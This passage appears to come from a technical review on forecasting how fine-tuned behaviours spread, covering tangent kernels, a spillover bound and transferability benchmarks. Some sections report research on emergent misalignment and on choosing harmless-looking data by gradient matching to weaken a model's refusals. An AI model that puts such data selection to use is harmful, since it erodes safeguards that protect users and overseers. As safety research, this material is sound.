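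A language model scores every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. For such a model, *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) writes the change in log-probabilities on the other input as a product of three factors. One is the gap between the model's probabilities on the training example and the desired answer, so an answer that the model already considers almost certain produces hardly any update. Another is the tangent kernel, which is now a matrix with a row and a column for every token. The third converts changes in scores on the other input into changes in log-probabilities. The formula describes a single training step, and its error shrinks with the square of the learning rate.

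### Why distance can give the wrong order

A simple model with a tangent kernel multiplies each of its two weights by one coordinate of the input and adds the results. Its gradient with respect to its weights is the input itself. Suppose its output on the training point (1, 0) is 1 too low. Gradient descent corrects this by raising the first weight by 1 and leaving the second unchanged, which changes the outputs on other points as follows.

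| Input | Change in output | Euclidean distance from (1, 0) | Cosine similarity to (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| (10, 0) | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1.41 | 0 |

Euclidean distance predicts that (10, 0), the farthest of the three points, will change least, but it changes most. Cosine similarity puts the points in the right order but doesn't predict how much each one changes. Its values for (0.9, 0.1) and (10, 0) are almost equal, although (10, 0) changes eleven times as much.

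Spread can also be stronger in one direction than the other. Training on (1, 0) changed the output on (10, 0) by 10. If the training point is instead (10, 0) and its output is 1 too low, raising the first weight by 0.1 corrects this and changes the output on (1, 0) by only 0.1. The distance between the two points is 9 in both cases, and no symmetric distance could predict both changes.

In a real network, the gradient is much more complicated than the input, but it involves the model's representations. If fine-tuning adjusted only the final layer, which multiplies the last representation by a matrix of weights, the gradient of an output would be that representation. The tangent kernel would then be the inner product of two representations. If all representations also had the same length, the kernel, cosine distance and Euclidean distance would rank contexts identically.

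Fine-tuning usually adjusts many layers, and the kernel is the sum of their contributions, as Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) use in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* to decide which layers to train. For one token position in each input, the chain rule gives the contribution of a weight matrix as

(*a* · *a*′) × (*b* · *b*′)

where *a* and *a*′ are the activations that enter the layer for the two inputs, and *b* and *b*′ list how sensitive the final output is to each number that leaves it. A distance between activations captures only the first factor. Two prompts can produce nearly the same activations at some layer while the later layers use them for different purposes. In that case *b* · *b*′ is close to zero, and training on one prompt barely affects the other through that layer. This gives some reason to expect representational distance to carry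 information about spread, and some reason to expect it to be incomplete.

### Tangent-space overlap and its lower bound

The kernel describes one example at a time, but fine-tuning has to fit many at once. Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) prove a lower bound on the resulting spread in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*. They measure spread by the spillover loss, which is half the average squared change in the model's output over the inputs of an evaluation context.

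The gradients of the training examples span the fine-tuning tangent space, which has *mk* dimensions for *m* examples with *k* outputs each. As long as the updates are small, gradient descent moves the weights almost entirely within this space. The question is whether it can do so without changing the outputs in the evaluation context.

For a weight movement *v* of length 1, let *q*(*v*) be the average of (∇*f*(*x*) · *v*)² over the evaluation inputs. The square of the tangent-space overlap, γ², is the smallest value of *q*(*v*) over all such *v* in the tangent space. Equivalently, γ² is the smallest eigenvalue of the average of ∇*f*(*x*)∇*f*(*x*)ᵀ over the evaluation inputs, restricted to the tangent space. If γ² is well above zero, every direction in which the training examples can push the weights also changes the evaluation outputs.

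The theorem states that

spillover loss ≥ *c*(γ‖*r*‖ / σ)²

where ‖*r*‖ is the combined size of the model's initial errors on the training examples, σ is the most that a movement of length 1 can change the training outputs, and *c* is a constant that does not depend on the model.

The proof is short for a model whose output is linear in its weights. To fit the examples, fine-tuning must change their outputs by *r*. A movement Δ of the weights changes these outputs by at most σ‖Δ‖, so any movement that fits the examples has length at least ‖*r*‖/σ. Gradient descent finds the shortest such movement, which lies in the tangent space. By the definition of overlap, a movement Δ in the tangent space causes an average squared change of at least γ²‖Δ‖² in the evaluation context. The spillover loss is half the average squared change, so it is at least ½(γ‖*r*‖/σ)².

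In the two-weight example, the tangent space is the horizontal axis, and ‖*r*‖ and σ are both 1. If the three points in the table are equally common in the evaluation context, γ² is the average of 0.81, 100 and 0, or 33.6. The bound gives a spillover loss of at least 16.8, which equals the true value. If the evaluation context contains only (0, 1), the overlap and the spread are both zero.

For a non-linear model, the gradients change as the weights move, which introduces two errors. The weights can drift out of the original tangent space, and the outputs no longer change in exact proportion to the weight movement. Awasthi and colleagues show that the drift grows with the square of the initial training error, while the movement inside the tangent space grows in proportion to it. If the initial error is small enough, the movement inside the space outweighs the drift, and the bound still holds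 with a smaller constant. Earlier theory used the same kind of argument to show that fine-tuning stays close to the original weights, and here that closeness makes the spread unavoidable.

### Experiments on small models

Awasthi and colleagues tested the idea on a linear model and on a small network with one attention layer, the component that lets a model combine information from different tokens. Each input was a sequence of five tokens, with 80 numbers per token. They trained each model on 5,000 examples drawn equally from two populations, A and B. They then changed the correct answers for a few examples from A, fine-tuned the model on those examples, and measured how much its outputs on B changed, averaging over 40 random trials per condition.

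In one set of experiments, the tokens of each population lay near a six-dimensional subspace, and the two subspaces shared between zero and six directions. With 32 fine-tuning examples, increasing the shared directions from zero to six raised the average spillover from 0.0026 to 0.1555 in the linear model (about 60-fold) and from 0.0062 to 0.1493 in the attention model (about 24-fold). Both populations had a mean of zero in every condition, and the average squared distance between a point from A and a point from B did not change, so neither quantity could have predicted these increases. A domain classifier flexible enough to recognise the subspaces would have ranked the conditions correctly, because populations with more shared directions are harder to tell apart.

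The covariance-scale experiments are stronger evidence against using any kind of distance to predict spread. Both populations again had a mean of zero, but the variance of B ranged from 1 to at least 64 times that of A. As the variance grew, points in B lay farther from the fine-tuning examples and became easier to tell apart from them, yet the spread increased. The theorem predicts this for a linear model with normally distributed inputs, where the lower bound rises in proportion to the variance of B. The spread increases because larger inputs have larger gradients, which is also why (10, 0) changed so much in the two-weight example. This effect is probably weaker in language models, most of which rescale their activations to a standard size before each layer.

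A common precaution against side effects is to penalise movement away from the original weights. In the attention model with 100 fine-tuning examples, this penalty substantially reduced the movement, but large overlap still produced large spread. The two-weight model shows why. If the penalty counts as much as the training error, the first weight rises by 0.5 instead of 1. The training point then changes by 0.5 and (10, 0) by 5, so the ratio is still ten, and the spread is smaller only because the model has not fully learned the edit. *The Geometry of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation* reports a related result, that fine-tuned models can move equally far from their original weights and differ widely in how much general capability they keep.

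These experiments support the mechanism, but they are a limited test of whether overlap can predict spread. In the subspace experiments, the number of shared directions determined both the overlap and the spread, so another measure that rose with that number would have looked just as good. The smallest eigenvalue also varied considerably between trials. The distances that failed were between raw inputs. Awasthi and colleagues did not test distances between a trained model's internal representations, which are the usual candidates in work on language models.

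### Limits of the bound

The guarantee weakens as the training set grows, because γ depends on the worst direction in the tangent space and every new example adds directions. Suppose the evaluation context contains only (10, 0), and we add a second training point, (0, 1), on which the output is already correct. Fine-tuning makes the same update as before and changes the evaluation output by 10. But the tangent space is now the whole plane, and moving vertically has no effect on the output at (10, 0), so γ is zero and the theorem gives no guarantee.

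Language models are an unfavourable case for the lower bound. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a single predicted token can add as many as 100,000 dimensions to the tangent space. The experiments used between 8 and 100 examples with one output each, whereas the insecure-code dataset has 6,000 examples, each with many tokens. For data of that size, the smallest eigenvalue is likely to be close to zero even when typical directions overlap strongly. The average overlap across directions, or the overlap along the direction fine-tuning takes, might predict spread better, but the lower bound does not cover either.

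Extra training examples can also redirect spread. Suppose the second training point is (0.9, 0.1) and its output must stay the same. The only solution raises the first weight by 1 and lowers the second by 9. The output on (0, 1), which did not change before, therefore falls by 9. Clarke and colleagues' contrast examples, which strengthened the nineteenth-century style for Michael, may have worked in a similar way. A calculation that includes all the training examples can capture this effect.

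The spillover loss squares each change, which removes the sign showing whether the trained behaviour becomes more or less common elsewhere. The kernel keeps this sign. A change in scores also does not translate directly into a change in behaviour, because a shift in log-odds that makes an occasional word frequent barely changes the probability of a very rare one.

Finally, the theorem assumes squared loss, under which training can reach exactly zero error and stop. Language models train on cross-entropy, which keeps pushing the probability of the desired token towards 1 without reaching it. The bound also holds only for small updates. Awasthi and colleagues ran no experiments on language models and describe their account of emergent misalignment as plausible, pending a more detailed study.

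### Is fine-tuning a language model close to linear?

The linear approximation holds over a whole training run if the outputs change as the gradients predict and the gradients stay roughly the same. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, were the first to test this extensively on a language model. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, which has 125 million parameters, on 14 text-classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class, and found consistent kernel behaviour on eight of them.

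Their thresholds were generous. They counted a task as linear if the linearized model achieved at least half the improvement that fine-tuning did. They advise readers to look at the underlying numbers. With 16 examples per class, a classifier built from the kernel almost matched fine-tuning on film-review sentiment (88.3% against 89.0%) but fell far behind on classifying questions by type (56.0% against 80.3%).

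The approximation worked best when the prompt made the task one the model could nearly do already, such as filling the blank in "It was ___" after a review. Malladi and colleagues' theoretical explanation is that a model already close to the right answer needs only a small update. By the same reasoning, a linear forecast should work better for behaviours that a model already produces under the right prompt than for new ones.

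They also proved that LoRA approximately preserves the kernel if its rank is high enough and full fine-tuning is close to linear. LoRA starts with one of its two matrices at zero and the other random, so its gradients are random projections of the full gradients, and random projections roughly preserve inner products.

Later work adds theoretical support but leaves partly open how close fine-tuning is to linear in practice. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) proves that a fine-tuned network can be approximated linearly around its pretrained weights, with an error that shrinks as the network gets wider. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues prove a bound for fine-tuning with a penalty on movement away from the original weights, and tested it on RoBERTa-base with LoRA. On a grammar task, the gap between the fine-tuned model and its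 linear approximation was 1.47 without the penalty, 1.12 with a strong one and 1.06 with the strongest. The strong penalty left accuracy unchanged at about 80%, but the strongest lowered it to 75%. On a sentiment task, the gap first grew as they strengthened the penalty, then shrank. They state that their analysis does not cover ordinary fine-tuning, which has no such penalty. A developer who adds the penalty as a precaution therefore moves the model closer to the conditions under which large overlap guarantees spread.

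Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*, provide evidence from larger models. They tracked an approximate tangent kernel while fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B with LoRA to judge the sentiment of financial text. The kernel's size changed, but its direction hardly did, and its cosine similarity to the initial kernel stayed above 0.99. A theorem in the paper shows that training then resembles training with the initial kernel at a varying speed, plus an error term. At a cosine of 0.99, that error is at most about 14% of the largest possible rate of change. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) cites a similar finding by Ren and Sutherland, that the relative influence of one example on others stays roughly stable during a language model's fine-tuning.

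The cosine summarises a whole table of kernel values and depends mostly on the largest ones, so even a cosine above 0.99 does not guarantee accurate forecasts of unexpected spread. Those forecasts depend on the kernel values between training examples and distant contexts, which may be small enough to double or change sign with almost no effect on the cosine.

Evidence from emergent misalignment fits the simple linear account less well. If squared-error training in a linear model quickly fits the examples, the outputs in other contexts should stop changing soon afterwards. But *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* tested checkpoints saved during fine-tuning and found that misalignment appeared late, after the model had almost finished learning the trained task. Only two of the 12 open models showed misalignment consistently across repeated runs. In the medical-data experiments, stopping early avoided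 the spread of untruthfulness in 67% of cases.

This timing is compatible with a linear mechanism. Cross-entropy loss keeps changing the weights after the model gives the right answers, a linear model learns some directions much more slowly than others, and a steady rise in log-odds can look like a sudden change in behaviour. But the timing does mean that forecasters have to specify how long training will last, because a distance or an overlap computed once, on the original model, is the same whether the run stops early or continues.

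### Overlap with directions that affect safety

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asks why fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests. It measures the damage by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's probability distributions over responses before and after fine-tuning. For a small movement Δ, the damage is approximately ½Δᵀ*F*Δ. The Fisher information matrix *F* is built from the gradients of the responses' log-probabilities, in the same way as the matrix behind tangent-space overlap. The formula is in effect the spillover loss for a safety context.

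In the two models examined, *F* had a few large eigenvalues and many small ones, so only a few directions in weight space matter much for safety. A random change to the weights would almost never move them far along these directions. If a model had a billion weights and 1,000 sensitive directions, those directions would account for about a millionth of the change's squared length. Harmless fine-tuning often weakens refusals, so the weight changes it makes cannot be random.

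Springer and colleagues distinguish two ways fine-tuning can cause damage. If the first gradient overlaps with the sensitive directions, the damage grows with the square of training time. If it does not, the curvature of the fine-tuning loss can still turn later gradients towards those directions. Movement along them then grows with the square of training time and the damage grows with the fourth power of training time, so doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16. This result applies early in training and assumes that the curvature does turn the gradients towards the sensitive directions. Springer and colleagues could not check that assumption on their models because the calculation takes too much computation. If the theory is right, zero overlap at the start of training does not guarantee safety.

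Their experiments test a simpler quantity, the overlap score, which applies the same formula to the change in weights. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets. A language model then rated the models' answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful).

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, full | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, full | Llama, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
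| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Summaries of conversations | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| 100 random school mathematics problems | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| 100 random general instructions | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| 100 general instructions selected by their gradients | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
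| Openly harmful examples | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

Under full fine-tuning, the overlap score was clearly higher for the bad advice and the openly harmful examples than for the three benign datasets. It did not clearly separate the benign data from the instructions selected by their gradients, although those instructions did almost as much damage as the bad advice. Under LoRA, the score had no clear relationship with harmfulness. Separating the categories is also easier than predicting the ratings, since on Qwen the supposedly benign mathematics problems produced a rating of 3.42, not far below the 3.86 for bad medical advice.

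Springer and colleagues present the score as a way to assess risk before deployment. Its formula uses the difference between the fine-tuned and original weights, so a developer can use it in place of a safety test after fine-tuning, but not to predict the result beforehand.

The two sets of general instructions provide more direct evidence for the role of gradients. Both come from the same harmless dataset, but one was chosen at random and the other was selected by gradient matching as likely to weaken safety. Full fine-tuning on the selected set raised Llama's harmfulness rating to 3.70, compared with 1.76 for the random set. LoRA fine-tuning on the selected set left the rating at 1.18, almost the same as before fine-tuning, even though a distance computed from the data and the original model would have been identical for full fine-tuning and LoRA.

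## Benchmarks of scores that predict which pretrained model or dataset will transfer

Public model libraries hold thousands of pretrained models, too many for a developer who wants to sort photographs of birds to fine-tune them all and find the best one. Since about 2019, researchers have proposed transferability scores, which rank the candidates without fine-tuning them and take little compute. Like representational distance, most of these scores predict the result of fine-tuning from the representations a model has beforehand. Researchers have tested them much more heavily than any predictor of where fine-tuned behaviours spread, and later tests found weaknesses that did not show up in the first papers.

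### Ranking candidates and grading the ranking

The survey *Understanding Knowledge Transferability for Transfer Learning* (2025) distinguishes two versions of the problem, in which the developer chooses either among pretrained models or among datasets to train on before the target task.

To test a score, researchers compute it for every candidate, then do the fine-tuning that the score is meant to replace. They fine-tune every candidate on the target task, measure its accuracy on held-out data, and compare the ranking by score with the ranking by accuracy. The usual measure of agreement is Kendall's τ, which is the share of candidate pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.5 means that the candidate with the higher score is the better one in 75% of pairs (You, Liu and colleagues, 2021, *LogME*).

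Many papers use a weighted τ, in which mistakes among the best candidates count more. Another measure, relative top-1 accuracy, divides the accuracy of the highest-scoring candidate by that of the most accurate one.

### Scores that need one pass through the target data

*LEEP* (Nguyen, Hassner and colleagues, 2020) proposed a score that uses the source model's labels, even if they make no sense for the new task. Suppose a source model can only tell cats from trucks, and the target task is to tell foxes from buses. The first step is to run the model on each target image and record the probabilities it gives to "cat" and "truck".

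| Image | Correct label | "Cat" | "Truck" | Resulting probability of the correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fox | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.74 |
| 2 | fox | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.62 |
| 3 | bus | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.68 |
| 4 | bus | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.68 |

The second step is to work out which target label each source label goes with. Over the four images, "cat" receives a total probability of 2.0, of which 1.6 falls on foxes, so "cat" indicates a fox with probability 0.8. By the same calculation, "truck" indicates a bus with probability 0.8. The third step combines the two sets of probabilities. For the first image, the probability of "fox" is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. LEEP is the average logarithm of the last column:

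LEEP = (1/*n*) Σᵢ log Σ_z *P*(*y*ᵢ | *z*) θ(*x*ᵢ)_z

Here θ(*x*ᵢ)_z is the probability the model assigns to source label *z* for image *i*, and *P*(*y*ᵢ | *z*) is the probability from the second step. In the example, LEEP is −0.39. A model that assigned 50% to cat and 50% to truck for every image would score −0.69, and a perfect score is 0. The names of the labels don't matter, so a model that consistently labelled foxes "trucks" and buses "cats" could score just as well.

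Other scores use the model's features, meaning its representation of each image just before the final classification step. Bao and colleagues proposed the H-score in 2019. *Exploiting Task Relationships in Continual Learning via Transferability-Aware Task Embeddings* (2025) gives its formula as

*H* = tr(cov(*f*)⁻¹ cov(E[*f* | *y*]))

where *f* is the feature vector and E[*f* | *y*] is its average within a class. With a single feature, this is the share of the feature's variance that lies between classes. If the feature is 1 and 3 for two foxes and 7 and 9 for two buses, the class averages are 2 and 8. Their variance is 9, the variance of all four values is 10, and *H* is 0.9. With many features, the inverse covariance matrix keeps features that repeat each other from counting twice.

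LogME treats each label as a weighted sum of the features plus random noise. The single best set of weights tends to overfit, so You and colleagues average the probability of the labels over all possible weights:

*p*(*y* | *F*) = ∫ *p*(*y* | *F*, *w*) *p*(*w*) d*w*

*F* contains the features of all the examples, and *w* contains the weights. The noise level and the typical size of the weights are set to make this average as large as possible. LogME is the logarithm of that maximum, divided by the number of examples. If there are several classes, LogME is computed for each one as a separate yes-or-no label, and the results are averaged. LogME does not need source labels, so it also works for language models, whose pretraining has no class labels.

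*Transferability Estimation using Bhattacharyya Class Separability* (Pándy, Agostinelli and colleagues, 2021) introduced the Gaussian Bhattacharyya coefficient (GBC), which measures how much the target classes overlap in the model's feature space. It fits a Gaussian to each class and computes the overlap of each pair of classes as ∫√(*p*(*x*)*q*(*x*)) d*x*, where *p* and *q* are their fitted distributions. The score is minus the sum of these overlaps. For two classes with one feature and a variance of 1, the overlap is 0.61 if their averages are 2 apart and 0.14 if they are 4 apart.

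The theory behind LEEP and GBC applies when a developer freezes the model and trains only a new final classifier. Pándy and colleagues note that no transferability score has a comparably strong guarantee when fine-tuning changes the whole model.

### Scores that compare two datasets

The optimal transport dataset distance, which Alvarez-Melis and Fusi proposed in 2020, compares labelled datasets directly. It matches the examples in one dataset to those in the other at the lowest total cost. The inputs in a pair can be compared as vectors, but there is no obvious distance between the label "fox" in one dataset and "bus" in another. As *Dataset Dynamics via Gradient Flows in Probability Space* (2020) explains, the method therefore represents each label by the distribution of all inputs that carry it. In its usual form, the cost of matching (*x*, *y*) to (*x*′, *y*′) is

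‖*x* − *x*′‖² + *W*₂²(α_y, α_y′)

where *W*₂ is a Wasserstein distance and α_y is the distribution of inputs with label *y*. *Generating Synthetic Datasets by Interpolating along Generalized Geodesics* (2023) reports that the distance correlates strongly with accuracy after transfer. It needs the source data, which developers often don't have, and *Busemann Functions in the Wasserstein Space* (2025) describes its cost as prohibitive and lists cheaper variants.

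*Task2Vec* (2019) uses one fixed model, the probe, to turn each task into a vector. The researcher retrains the probe's final classifier on the task and computes the Fisher information of the probe's weights, which measures how sensitive the predictions are to each weight. Tasks that depend on the same weights get similar vectors.

Like spread, transfer can be stronger in one direction than the other, which a symmetric distance cannot show. For example, Pándy and colleagues write that ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, is probably a very good source for the much smaller CIFAR-10, but probably not the reverse.

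### Why the first results looked so good

Nguyen and colleagues tested LEEP on 200 target tasks drawn from CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes. LEEP's Pearson correlation with accuracy was at least 0.94, whether they fine-tuned the whole model or retrained only its final classifier.

Each of the 200 tasks contained a random number of classes between 2 and 100, and tasks with more classes are harder. LEEP also falls as the number of classes rises. For an uninformative model, it is −0.69 with two equally common classes and −4.61 with 100. In *How stable are Transferability Metrics evaluations?*, Agostinelli, Pándy and colleagues (2022) checked how much this matters by ranking such tasks by their number of classes alone. Averaged over four image collections, the weighted τ was 0.87 for the number of classes, 0.88 for LEEP and 0.90 for GBC. When every task had the same number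 of classes, LEEP fell to 0.42 and GBC to 0.54, while LogME rose from −0.78 to 0.46.

*Newer is not always better* (2021) attributes the H-score's instability to poor estimates of the covariance matrix, and finds that a more cautious estimate makes the score competitive with newer ones. The data from Nguyen and colleagues fit this explanation. The H-score had no significant correlation with performance in 11 of their 23 settings, and all 11 combined a small target dataset with a ResNet-18, which has 512 features. These datasets typically had only 250 images, too few to estimate an invertible 512-by-512 matrix. With a smaller network of 64 features, the H-score worked on small datasets and usually beat LEEP.

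Choosing among models was harder than ranking target tasks. When Nguyen and colleagues compared nine source models on CIFAR-100, LEEP predicted accuracy well when they retrained only the final classifier, but none of the scores they tried did when they fine-tuned the whole model. Pándy and colleagues fine-tuned nine architectures on each of eight datasets and found an average weighted τ of 0.47 for GBC, 0.39 for LEEP, 0.22 for the H-score and 0.15 for LogME. Kaichao You and colleagues had reported that LogME beat LEEP by a large margin.

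### A stress test with 715,000 variations

These contradictions led Agostinelli and colleagues to vary the experiment itself, which they define as a pool of source models, a target dataset and a measure for grading the ranking. They compared five scores: the four that need one pass through the data, and N-LEEP, a variant of LEEP that sorts the features into clusters and uses these in place of source labels.

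About 297,000 of the variations involved semantic segmentation, which means labelling every pixel in an image. Their source models shared an architecture but were trained on different datasets. The other 418,000 or so involved image classification, with 19 architectures all trained on ImageNet.

To measure stability, they took pairs of experiments that differed in one component, computed Kendall's τ between the two resulting rankings of the five scores, and averaged τ over the pairs. An average of 1 means that changing the component never changes the ranking, and 0 means that the two rankings are, on average, uncorrelated.

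| Component changed | Stability, segmentation | Stability, classification |
|---|---|---|
| Target dataset | 0.23 | 0.62 |
| Measure used for grading | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Pool of source models | 0.60 | 0.80 |

A stability of 0.23 means that two segmentation experiments with different target datasets agree on which of two scores is better only about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The stability values for the pool of models are probably too high, because each segmentation pool contained 11 of the 16 available models, so any two pools shared at least six. The 715,000 variations are also far from independent, since they reuse the results of about 440 fine-tuned models.

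The best score also depended on the task.

| Score | Best of the five in segmentation | Best of the five in classification |
|---|---|---|
| LogME | 56% | 17% |
| H-score | 18% | 3% |
| GBC | 13% | 6% |
| LEEP | 9% | 1% |
| N-LEEP | 4% | 73% |

Even within classification, N-LEEP was best in 93% of experiments graded by Pearson correlation but only 30% of those graded by relative top-1 accuracy, where LogME led with 53%. These percentages only compare each score with the other four and don't measure whether its predictions were good enough to use.

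### Medical images

Most of these benchmarks use photographs of everyday objects, which resemble the images the source models learned from. Chaves, Bissoto and colleagues (2023), in *The Performance of Transferability Metrics does not Translate to Medical Tasks*, tested seven scores on brain scans, breast tissue and skin lesions. They fine-tuned ten architectures on each task with 75 settings each, for a total of 2,250 models. LogME was among the best scores for brain tumours, with a τ of 0.58, but its correlation was negative for skin lesions. Every score was similarly unstable, and the paper advises practitioners not to rely on them yet to choose models for medical image analysis.

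LEEP did much better on images from other medical datasets, with a τ of 0.78 on a second set of breast-tissue images. But for this test, Chaves and colleagues computed it on models they had already fine-tuned, using the correct labels for the new images. A developer who had both could measure the model's accuracy directly.

Claßen, Sourget and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of transferability estimation metrics for medical imaging*, examined how much the rankings depend on the sample of target data. For each of eight medical target datasets, they used 12 source models and computed seven scores on random subsets of 5% to 75% of the training images. They drew five subsets of each size, all with the original class proportions.

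A 5% subset of the breast ultrasound data has about 27 images. LogME ranked a model trained on blood cells first on four of the five subsets of this size and last on the other. LEEP ranked the same model last on all five, but its ranking of a model trained on abdominal scans varied from first to fifth. The rankings became more stable as the subsets grew, but they still agreed poorly with the fine-tuning results even when the scores used all the training data.

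The fine-tuning results were not a stable standard of comparison either. On breast ultrasound, a model trained on colon tissue ranked second by accuracy and eleventh by AUROC. The test set has only 156 images, and the reported accuracies imply that the best model got 138 right, while this model and three others tied for second with 134. Rankings also varied with the fine-tuning sample. The blood-cell model ranked third by AUROC after fine-tuning on all the data, but sixth and tenth after fine-tuning on two different 5% subsets. On the blood-cell dataset, every source model reached an AUROC of at least 0.99, so their order there hardly matters.

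### Language tasks

Vu, Wang and colleagues (2020) ran the first large study of this kind on language, *Exploring and Predicting Transferability across NLP Tasks*. They fine-tuned BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters, on one task and then another, for every pair of 33 tasks. They wanted to predict which first task would help most with the second.

They compared two ways of turning a task into a vector. TextEmb is the average of BERT's final-layer representations over all the inputs in a dataset. Zhao and colleagues compare the same kind of vector, taken from a different layer and averaged over different tokens, when they measure the distance between system prompts. TaskEmb adapts Task2Vec to language and uses gradients, so it depends on the correct answers as well as the inputs. It also requires fine-tuning BERT on each task first. With either vector, they predict that the task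 with the highest cosine similarity to the target will help most.

The table shows the average position each method gave the best source task when ranking 32 candidates for a target task with at most 1,000 training examples. A perfect method would score 1, and a random order would average 16.5.

| Target tasks | Ranking by dataset size | TextEmb | TaskEmb | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification and regression | 9.8 | 8.6 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
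| Question answering | 13.6 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Labelling words in a sentence | 20.3 | 8.5 | 4.4 | 4.2 |

TextEmb, the plain average of representations, did almost as well as the gradient-based TaskEmb for question answering but much worse for labelling words. TextEmb grouped datasets by where their text came from, so tasks built from the same newspaper corpus lay close together. TaskEmb also placed two part-of-speech datasets near each other, although their texts came from different sources. For classification tasks with all their training data, TextEmb gave the best source an average rank of 13.1, worse than the 8.5 from ranking by dataset size.

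Both methods failed to predict some surprising cases. For example, with little target data, DROP, a reading test that requires arithmetic, benefited most from training on word-labelling tasks. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) later found again that Task2Vec-style vectors were better than dataset size for choosing which task to train on first.

### Tests on large language models in 2026

Running the data through every model even once takes too much compute when there are tens of thousands of models. *ModelLens* (2026) instead predicts rankings from leaderboard results and descriptions of the models. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) examines how well benchmark results before fine-tuning predict results afterwards, in language models with 240 million and one billion parameters. The correlation was stronger in the larger models for accuracy, but weaker for the models' confidence in their answers.

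*SAE as a Crystal Ball* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to predicting spread, because it forecasts how fine-tuning on one subject changes a model's accuracy in others. The method uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a list of thousands. Many of these features correspond to a recognisable concept.

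The forecast has two steps. First, the researchers place two worked examples from the training data in the prompt and record which 100 features change most. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a set of 817 mathematics problems, 57 of these features were also among the 100 that changed most after fine-tuning. With 28,672 features in total, chance would produce less than one match on average. Second, they measure how active the 100 features are on questions from another subject. Alternatively, they measure how much the features change when the prompt contains five worked examples from that subject.

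Three models were fine-tuned on the mathematics problems and tested on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions in 14 subjects. The Pearson correlation between the score and the size of the accuracy change was above 0.6 for the simpler version of the score and above 0.75 for the version with worked examples. For Qwen, the version with worked examples had a correlation of 0.77 after fine-tuning on code and 0.71 after fine-tuning on health dialogues. A predictor that used the activations directly, without first finding the features likely to change, showed no meaningful correlation.

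These correlations probably overstate how well the method would predict changes in advance. Zhang and colleagues computed them on the subjects that changed most and least, and choosing subjects this way requires knowing the outcome and tends to raise the correlation. One subject can also dominate the correlation. In Gemma2-9B-Instruct, accuracy fell by 9.3% in engineering and by no more than 3.7% in any other subject. The score predicts only the size of a change, not whether accuracy rises or falls, though in these experiments it nearly always fell.

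The score also correlated poorly with changes after reinforcement learning. The correlation became strong when the researchers replaced the predicted features with those that reinforcement learning had actually changed, so the failure was in the first step, predicting which features would change.

### What carries over to spread

LEEP, LogME, the H-score and GBC are calculated from a model and a labelled target dataset, without using the training context. Suppose a developer wants to know whether goblin metaphors trained under the Nerdy prompt will appear in answers to tax questions. The developer could label a set of tax answers by whether they mention a goblin, and the scores would then indicate how easily the model could learn to tell the two kinds of answer apart. They would be the same whether the developer planned to train the Nerdy personality or something unrelated. Scores computed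 on the fine-tuned model would reflect the training, but by then it would be simpler to ask the model some tax questions and count the answers that mention goblins.

The dataset comparisons do take both contexts into account. TextEmb is easy to apply because it needs only the prompts, but it would give the same result for two datasets with identical requests, one answered with secure code and the other with insecure code. The optimal transport distance and TaskEmb include the answers, so they need correct or at least expected answers in the evaluation context. *Transferability Estimation Based On Principal Gradient Expectation* (Qi, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) compares average gradients computed without labels, which might avoid this requirement. However, it computes them on randomly initialised networks, so the score cannot reflect what a particular language model has learned about goblins,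 tax or insecure code.

All these methods are designed to predict how well a model will do a desired task, not to find contexts where an unwanted behaviour will appear. A high rank correlation would not show that they can find these contexts, because a method could score well and still miss the one that matters. Such errors matter less when choosing a model, because a developer loses little by picking the second best.

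The benchmarks are more useful as a guide to testing predictors of spread. Changing the target dataset altered the conclusions more than any other change, so a distance that predicts spread in one set of evaluation contexts needs testing on others. A baseline for spread as simple as counting classes would be how often the behaviour occurs in each context before fine-tuning. Rankings of fine-tuned models can change with the training sample, so researchers studying spread have to repeat their fine-tuning runs to tell a failed prediction from a noisy outcome.

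Zhang and colleagues' method could be adapted more directly, because its simpler version needs only questions from the evaluation context. A developer could put a few goblin-filled answers in the prompt, see which features change, and look for other contexts where those features are active. However, the first step would be unreliable for the Nerdy personality itself, because OpenAI trained that personality by reinforcement learning.

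## Tests of whether distance between domains predicts a drop in accuracy

Most transferability benchmarks rank many candidate models for one task. Related studies estimate how much accuracy a single trained model will lose on new kinds of input. This is closer to the problem of spread, which also involves one trained model and many contexts in which it might behave differently.

### How the tests work

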